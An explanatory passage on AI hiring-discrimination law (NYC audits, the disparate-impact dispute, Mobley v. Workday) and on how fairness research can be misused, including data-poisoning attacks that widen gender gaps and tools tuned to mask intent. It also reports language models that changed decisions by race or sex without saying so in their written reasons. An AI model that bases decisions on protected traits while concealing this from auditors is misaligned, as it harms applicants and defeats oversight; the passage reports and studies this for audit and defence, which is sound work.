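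In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcing New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

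### The federal turn against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In December the Justice Department began removing the doctrine from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Title VII, which covers employers, is harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked in February 2026 whether those provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

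The Office mainly argues that the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. An employer who fears a lawsuit over a gap between groups can close the gap by making decisions based on race. The Office's chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination because the city had no strong basis for believing it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Employers can be tempted to close a gap by using race. In the worked pool, selecting two more people from B would avoid a four-fifths flag and cost far less than a validity study.

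The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

1. Courts would presume that a job requirement is related to the job. The employer would have to show only that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
2. The people complaining would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
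3. They would also need evidence of an available alternative that works equally well and has less effect on their group.

A group of former EEOC officials, including two former chairs, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. In their view, the majority in *Ricci* had already resolved the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination, but the Office relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also say the Office identified no evidence that employers were pressured into decisions based on race. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems for unjustified barriers.

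The difference matters for the postcode program described earlier, which selected far more of group A than of group B. Nobody designed it to exclude B, and an employer could call it rational because applicants from the favoured part of the city were more often qualified. Under the 1991 law, the employer would have to prove that using postcodes was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Office's reading, applicants from B would probably lose unless they could point to an equally good alternative, and they would usually need the employer's data to find one.

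The Office is right that the incentive exists, but neither side has measured how often employers act on it. Title VII already forbids acting on it, as the New Haven case showed. Looking for intent also works poorly for machine learning, because a model can pick up proxies without anyone intending it. An employer with no reason to compare selection rates may never discover this.

The agencies have started to act on the opinion. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from its hiring regulations. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In October it sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth noted in July that existing requirements remain in effect until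 the EEOC completes its planned changes.

The Office's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts, so applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But another federal change could affect New York's audits. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a July vote to propose that employers no longer report their workforce demographics. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from those reports, so the city might have to define its own.

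### State laws and the European Union

Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using the systems would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the start date to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the act with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

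Other states have mostly extended existing discrimination law to software. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Illinois also forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. They don't require a bias test, but a court may consider whether the employer did one and how good it was. Unlike New York's law, the regulations therefore give employers a reason to test for age and disability bias too.

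Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents an employer from citing its use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An applicant still has to prove discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for an earlier stage, when systems are being developed. It classifies systems for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must examine their training and testing data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, because gaps between groups are hard to find without knowing who belongs to each group. Unlike New York's law, the act does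 not prescribe a particular ratio. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of who is liable for a hiring tool is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday was not the prospective employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Under that theory, Workday can be liable for how its software does the hiring work that employers hand over to it.

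On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action against Workday under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. Unlike in most class actions, people must choose to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined this one. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

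On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, and argues that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it acted as an agent.

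The first dispute over the collective is whether the software assessed these people at all. To belong, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe applying to 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

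If many of the applications never went through the software, including them would make any effect it had harder to detect. Suppose a feature lowered an older applicant's chance of an interview by five percentage points but assessed only 18% of applications, the same as the share of those employers that had turned on such a feature. The average effect across all applications would be 0.9 points. Detecting a gap that small takes about 31 times as many applicants as detecting a five-point gap. The plaintiffs therefore need records of which applications each feature assessed.

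They also need applicants' ages. Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation dates could be a rough substitute, but people who graduated late would appear younger than they are, which would tend to make any real gap look smaller.

Even with both kinds of record, adding up results from different employers could mislead. Suppose one employer interviews 50% of its applicants and another interviews 10%, and both treat older and younger people alike. The first has 800 younger and 200 older applicants, while the second has 200 younger and 800 older. Together they interview 420 of the 1,000 younger applicants and 180 of the 1,000 older ones, so the interview rate for older applicants is 0.43 times the rate for younger applicants, although neither employer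 favours anyone by age. The plaintiffs would have to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs, then combine those comparisons. To justify a single nationwide case, they would also want to show that each feature produces a similar gap at different employers.

Workday has an argument about causation too. It says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had turned on one of the features. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better test would include all applicants and calculate

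effect of the feature = age gap where it is on − age gap where it is off.

If the interview rate is 10 percentage points lower for older applicants than for younger ones at employers that use the feature, and 6 points lower at similar employers that don't, the feature may have added 4 points to the gap. If the gap is 6 points in both groups, Workday's argument is much stronger. Comparing the same employers before and after they turned the feature on would be better, since employers that choose to use it may differ in other ways. Either side could also run a correspondence test of age on the software, which would show whether the features respond to age, but not how many real applicants lost an interview because of it.

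A gap caused by the software would not settle the case either. The age law allows a practice that affects older people more if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, but the defendant has to prove this. Workday would want evidence that the scores predict who does a job well, which requires performance records from its customers.

Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills reports that if she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually.

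## Using the same research to increase unfairness, and the safeguards proposed, 2016 to 2026

Most of the American laws and lawsuits of the 2020s concern organisations that say they never meant to discriminate. But an organisation that did want to exclude a group could use many of the measurements and simulations from fairness research to do it, so the research has dual use. How much this matters depends on what wrongdoers would learn from the research that they couldn't learn more easily elsewhere.

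### One calculation for opposite aims

As a stylised example, suppose a city has 80 places on a training course, and 100 people from each of groups A and B apply. Fifty people from A and 30 from B would complete the course. An official simulates three admission rules, and for each one records the share of the 200 decisions that are wrong and the gap between the groups' selection rates, in percentage points:

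| Admission rule | Places for A | Places for B | Error | Gap | Error + ½ × gap | Error − ½ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 48 | 32 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Test score and interview | 42 | 38 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Test score and home district | 62 | 18 | 15 | 44 | 37 | −7 |

An official who cares only about accuracy chooses the test score. One who adds a fairness penalty of half a point for each point of the gap chooses the test and interview, which have the lowest total. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the penalty into a reward for a larger gap. The rule that uses home districts then has the lowest total, although it makes the most mistakes and gives B only 18 of the 80 places.

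Any version of this calculation can also be used to increase unfairness. To find the rule with the smallest gap, the official has to estimate the gap under every rule, which also reveals the rule with the largest. Researchers include harmful policies in published simulations as warnings, so leaving them out would defeat much of the simulations' purpose. In the lending example based on Liu and colleagues' model, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of the disadvantaged group. This result gives lenders who want to help the group a reason to avoid that policy, but it also shows those who want to harm the group that a policy can do damage while looking generous.

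A simulation would help a wrongdoer most with delayed harm, because a gap in selection rates is visible as soon as the decisions are made, while damage to credit records or skills may take years to appear. But forecasts of delayed harm are often wrong about its size, and choosing the policy with the most extreme forecast makes this worse. Suppose 20 policies would each widen a gap by 5 points, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest forecast will be about 10.6 points on average, but that policy will widen the gap by only 5. People searching for the fairest policy will likewise tend to get less improvement than forecast. A wrongdoer may mind less, since widening the gap by 5 points still serves the purpose.

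### Data mining as cover

Barocas and Selbst described a more practical danger in their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Bias can enter a program by accident through its examples, its target or its inputs, and they pointed out that a prejudiced employer can use each of these routes on purpose. For example, the employer could insist that its past decisions, which it knows to be biased, are a reliable guide to who is a good worker. It could also judge people by facts too crude to distinguish the able members of a group from the rest. Or it could have the program infer who belongs to a protected group and mark those people down, without asking anyone's race.

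This is masking, and the law already covers it, because deliberately excluding a group is disparate treatment whatever tool the employer uses. But intent is hard to prove. If an employer predicts how long applicants will stay instead of how well they will work, and this excludes many people from group B, an outsider can't tell from the results whether the employer wanted that effect, overlooked it, or knew about it and accepted it.

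Barocas and Selbst nevertheless thought that accidental discrimination was the more pressing problem, because it is probably far more common and is easier to overlook. Discrimination in employment is already hard to prove, so they saw little reason for a consciously prejudiced employer to adopt a complicated and expensive way of hiding it. This is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than a count of cases, and successful masking would rarely appear in any count. The point about expense has also weakened since 2016, because a small firm can now rent a language model and tell it in plain English whom to prefer, although this leaves a written record of the request.

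### Deliberate discrimination with simple tools

A well-known American case of deliberate discrimination by hiring software involved an age cutoff that anyone could have programmed. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. One rejected applicant reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth and was offered an interview, in effect running a correspondence test with a single pair of applications. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, or roughly $1,800 per rejected applicant.

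Advertisers needed even less skill to exclude people, because Facebook supplied the tool. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and excluded users to whom the company had assigned an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The purchase showed only that such exclusion was possible. In 2017 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that dozens of large employers had shown job advertisements only to people in particular age groups. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. In a 2022 case, the US Justice Department alleged that Facebook's own delivery programs also used protected traits to decide who would see housing advertisements.

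None of these organisations needed a simulation, a fairness constraint or a list of proxies. Others may still use such methods undetected, because simple schemes are the easiest to catch. iTutorGroup's rule was discovered because changing an applicant's date of birth reversed the decision. That test would not have exposed a rule built on many weak proxies.

### Tampering with training data

Fairness research could also help outsiders make a system less fair. In data poisoning, a person adds misleading records to the data a program learns from. Most research on poisoning examines attempts to make programs less accurate, but since 2020 a few researchers have tested whether poisoning can also widen the gap between groups.

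Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tested poisoning, which adds false records to the data, on 2,000 invented people and on ProPublica's records of 6,167 defendants in Florida. On the invented data, poisoning increased the disparity at every level tested, and more so when the groups already differed a lot. On the real data, the gap grew with the number of false records, usually by more than accuracy fell. The effect was weaker on programs built from decision trees. When the attacker did not know the details of the program, results became erratic once the false records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough for the operator to notice.

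In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) tested ways to widen gaps between men and women, using data on German borrowers, drug use and the Florida defendants. Their methods usually widened the gaps more than the method of Solans and colleagues did. An existing method designed to reduce accuracy did so effectively but affected fairness much less, so an operator who has protected a program against one kind of tampering can't assume it is safe from the other.

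The largest effects come from Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, who used the same three sources of data and four common types of program. These are the ranges across the four types when there were as many false records as real ones:

| Data | Increase in the gap between men's and women's selection rates | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| German borrowers | 15 to 78 points | 19 to 41 points |
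| Drug use | 58 to 79 points | 21 to 41 points |
| Florida defendants | 11 to 78 points | 4 to 42 points |

In four of the 12 combinations, the gap in true or false positive rates reached its maximum of 100 points. Accuracy fell by more than 18 points in 11 of the 12, although Chan and Tong describe the method as stealthy and say it maintains overall performance. Some loss is unavoidable when the gap is that wide because, given the base rates in these data, a program that selected everyone of one gender and nobody of the other would be correct for only 51% to 62% of people. An organisation that tested such a program on clean records would probably notice something was wrong.

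A smaller, better hidden gap is the more realistic threat, though comparing selection rates by group would often reveal that too. Chan and Tong acknowledge that the tampering may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group concerned. Their experiments used small public datasets and fairly simple programs, and assumed that the attacker could insert records, which may be the hardest part at a real bank or employer. They did not test programs that already had a fairness correction. The results are therefore good evidence that someone who controls much of the training data can create a large gap, but only weak evidence of how often anyone could do so in practice.

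Someone who makes a program unfair may have motives other than hostility to the group it harms. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might make a government agency's program unfair to discredit the agency, or bias lending decisions for profit. This research also has honest uses. Solans and colleagues point out that their method can estimate the most harm that a small number of accidental labelling mistakes could do. They also cite researchers who added "antidote" records to make a program fairer.

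### Warnings from research on public opinion

The debate about misusing social simulations has mostly concerned propaganda, not discrimination. Paweł Sobkowicz, who uses methods from physics to model how opinions spread, warned in 2019 that models fitted to detailed data about real people could let someone test a political or commercial campaign before running it. In *Social Depolarization and Diversity of Opinions* (2023), he repeats the concern that companies, politicians and populist movements could end up using "too accurate" models for guidance.

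In 2019, Sobkowicz proposed using the models defensively, to make people more aware of manipulation and help detect it. The 2023 article follows a related principle, that modellers should work on problems whose solution would benefit society. It presents simulations in which people with different opinions stay connected instead of splitting into camps. Sobkowicz says these results don't show how to reduce polarisation in a real country. They are therefore an example of choosing a constructive subject, but not evidence that the choice prevents misuse.

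The proposal about detection can be extended to discrimination by analogy. An auditor could simulate many employers that apply the same test to everyone, see how large a gap usually results, and look more closely at real employers with much larger gaps. If the simulated employers had gaps of 4 to 14 points and a real one had a gap of 30, the auditor would have good reason to ask for its records. The larger gap would not prove intent, because different causes can produce the same pattern, as they did on Schelling's checkerboard and in the simulated promotion ladders. The comparison would also miss an employer whose deliberate bias added only a few points, because its gap would stay within the simulated range.

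### A draft code of ethics

Anzola, Barbrook-Johnson and Gilbert published a draft code of ethics for agent-based social simulation in 2022. It contains two provisions for institutions and 13 for individual projects. Several of the project provisions are relevant here:

- Plan how people will use the model, and also plan for uses nobody intended.
- Watch for bias in the data and theory behind the model.
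- Involve the people or organisations that the model represents.
- Make sure that the model doesn't represent any group in an inappropriate or inequitable way.
- Make all the code and analysis open, with documentation.

The provisions on biased data and on how a model represents groups apply directly to discrimination. The provision on unintended uses applies only indirectly, since the draft has no rule against designing a discriminatory policy. The draft also has no guidance on what to do when provisions conflict. For example, a researcher who foresees a harmful use of a model might want to withhold some of the code, but the draft calls for sharing all of it.

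*Ethical Dimensions to Empirical Applications of Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Polhill, Borit and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2022 article and concentrates on models of real situations. That focus is sensible because an employer might be able to use a model fitted to its own applicants to find which rule would exclude the most people from group B in its town. A simulation of two invented groups can't be used for that, though it may show that some kinds of rule widen a gap.

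A code can influence researchers who want to behave well, and it gives journals and funders something to refer to. It has little influence over an employer that uses the published work but does not belong to a research community. The 2022 paper cautions that a code alone does not guarantee ethical behaviour and needs training, administration and enforcement to support it.

### Publishing or withholding

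Someone who only wants to exclude a group gains little from published fairness research. iTutorGroup's rule required no expertise, and the link between postcodes and race has been public knowledge in America for decades. The research is more useful to someone who wants the exclusion to look accidental, or who wants to tamper with another organisation's data, because tested software saves them skilled work. Both Solans and colleagues and Mehrabi and colleagues published their code, and Mehrabi's group acknowledged that "in the wrong hands" such tools could help an attacker.

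Later work illustrates both sides of the argument. A separate team re-examined the work of Mehrabi and colleagues for a reproducibility challenge, and public code makes such checks much easier. Chan and Tong then used two of the published methods as baselines and produced a stronger one. They and the two earlier teams hoped their work would lead to better protection, but none of them developed a defence, so that benefit depends on other people developing one.

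Withholding fairness research more generally would make auditors' work much harder. Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's approach to policing only because the company had published its algorithm. ProPublica released its COMPAS data, which allowed Chouldechova and others to examine the dispute over the tool's error rates and later allowed another researcher to find a mistake in ProPublica's own figures. All three poisoning studies also used the data. Keeping the data private would have denied people who study attacks one convenient test, but the public would also know much less about COMPAS.

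The people a system rejects would lose too. They can win a disparate impact case by showing that a less harmful alternative exists, but to find one they have to compare the errors and gaps of several rules, as in the training-course table. An employer already has the data and can pay for the analysis, while applicants usually depend on published methods and on whatever records a court makes the employer hand over.

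*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) also defends building such tools, on the grounds that manipulators can already try any method on real people while ethical researchers usually can't, so a simulation mainly helps defenders catch up. The argument partly applies to hiring, since a prejudiced employer can experiment on its applicants but no ethical researcher would set up a discriminatory employer. However, a simulation could also make it safer for an employer to prepare to discriminate, because it involves no real applicants who may sue. Researchers can also already study real employers by sending them fictitious applications.

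*Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of public debate, takes a stronger position. It acknowledges that the model could become an effective tool for manipulating opinion, but holds that scientists are responsible only for making their results freely available, and that the consequences are up to those who use them. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a researcher who foresees a specific misuse, and could make it harder with little burden on anyone else, has some responsibility to do so. In most fairness research, though, such a step would also significantly hinder auditors and applicants, who need the same measurements that a wrongdoer would use.

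### Records that can prove intent

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter who rejects someone may not know the real reason or may lie about it, and an investigator cannot rerun the recruiter's decision with a different applicant, as they could with a program. This requires laws that make organisations keep the training data, the outcome the program learned to predict, the inputs they considered and the procedure that produced the final rule, and that give investigators access to these records.

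With those records, an investigator can divide a gap into parts. Suppose an employer trained a tool to predict how long employees will stay, and it selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The investigator retrains it on the same people to predict quality of work, and it selects 50% of A and 46% of B. Eight of the 12 points came from the choice of what to predict, so the employer has to explain that choice. If its files show that it compared both versions and chose the one with the larger gap, even though that version was no better for the business, the case that it intended to discriminate becomes much stronger. Kleinberg and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to the choice of inputs and of training procedure. They attribute any remaining gap to disadvantages that people had before they applied.

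A program with the sign of its fairness penalty reversed would be the clearest evidence of intent to discriminate, because its code would reward a wider gap between groups. Courts normally get less direct evidence of a human manager's motives. Misusing fairness research therefore helps a wrongdoer less than it first appears to, provided that the records survive.

Experimental evidence supports recording intermediate steps as well as final decisions. When Zhao and colleagues simulated hiring committees with a GPT model, the simulated members privately raised concerns about career gaps for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who did not, although the two groups were hired at similar rates. In another comparison, the members asked for further investigation of 30.5% of White British candidates and 35.7% of Black British candidates. When a single copy of the model made the decision,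 the rate exceeded 87% for both groups, with almost no difference between them. An auditor who saw only the final decisions would have missed both patterns.

These records existed because the researchers told the models to record their views in a fixed format. A company could omit that instruction or tell its model to keep its reasons neutral. Written reasons are also the least reliable part of a record, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested changed decisions because of race or sex without mentioning either. Inputs, scores, instructions and software versions are harder to explain away. An organisation that knows what an auditor will measure can game the audit, so records from ordinary use are more useful than results from a test arranged in advance.

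Retention has practical limits too. If an employer distorted the data before training began, by advertising only where few members of B would see the job, the program's files will show no sign of it. An employer that rents a language model doesn't have its training data, and the supplier may withdraw the version the employer used. Someone could also steal or misuse the stored details of applicants, including their race or disability. Still, the dispute over which applications Workday's software assessed shows the value of retention rules like California's.

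### The evidence for other safeguards

Researchers increasingly declare what their work is for. Zhao and colleagues say that their simulation is for auditing and not for screening real candidates. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) names targeted persuasion and manipulation as possible misuses and calls for ethical review, transparency and privacy safeguards in real applications. These statements can't prevent misuse, but they make it harder for a later user to claim that the researchers recommended it. A stated purpose is more useful when an organisation has to declare it before building a system, because an investigator can then compare it with what the program was trained to do. Stating a good purpose to a model may achieve nothing. When the simulated committees were given a general reminder to avoid bias, their overall unfairness score rose from 8.6 to 10.1,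 whereas the targeted instructions described earlier did help.

**Participation of affected groups.** People subject to a system often know things its records leave out. In the New York foster care simulation, the data contained nobody who had been reported but never entered care, and the families concerned could have described how those reports came about. The iTutorGroup case is better evidence, because a rejected applicant exposed the rule, but it supports giving applicants a way to question decisions more than consulting them during design. Consultation can easily become a formality if participants have no power to delay or stop a project. They also need to see results for their own group, which requires someone to collect data on group membership.

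Synthetic data are invented records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. They let researchers share a simulation without exposing anyone's criminal or medical history, and they can fill gaps in official data, as Lum and Isaac's synthetic population of Oakland did for drug use. But they do little to prevent research from being used to increase unfairness. The tampering that Solans and colleagues studied worked on both synthetic data and data about real defendants, so a method developed on one can transfer to the other. Synthetic data that accurately reproduce the link between postcode and race can also help people choose proxies for race to discriminate with, as well as help researchers study them.

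In a staged release, a researcher can publish the findings first, give the code to a few trusted auditors, and decide later whether to release it to everyone. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (2025) has a simpler safeguard. Its code omits the detailed prompts to prevent misuse. Nobody has measured whether omissions like this prevent any harm, and they make it harder for other researchers to check the results. They may also protect less than they once did, since a language model can often write a working program or prompt from a published description.

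Restricting publication is easiest to justify for a working attack on a system that is in use. Security researchers commonly tell the operator about such a weakness first and publish the details after it has had time to fix it. The same practice would suit someone who discovers how to corrupt a particular lender's data. It is much less suitable for a general method of measuring gaps, because there is no single operator to warn and no repair to wait for. If a researcher discovers that an employer is deliberately discriminating, warning the employer first could also let it destroy the evidence.
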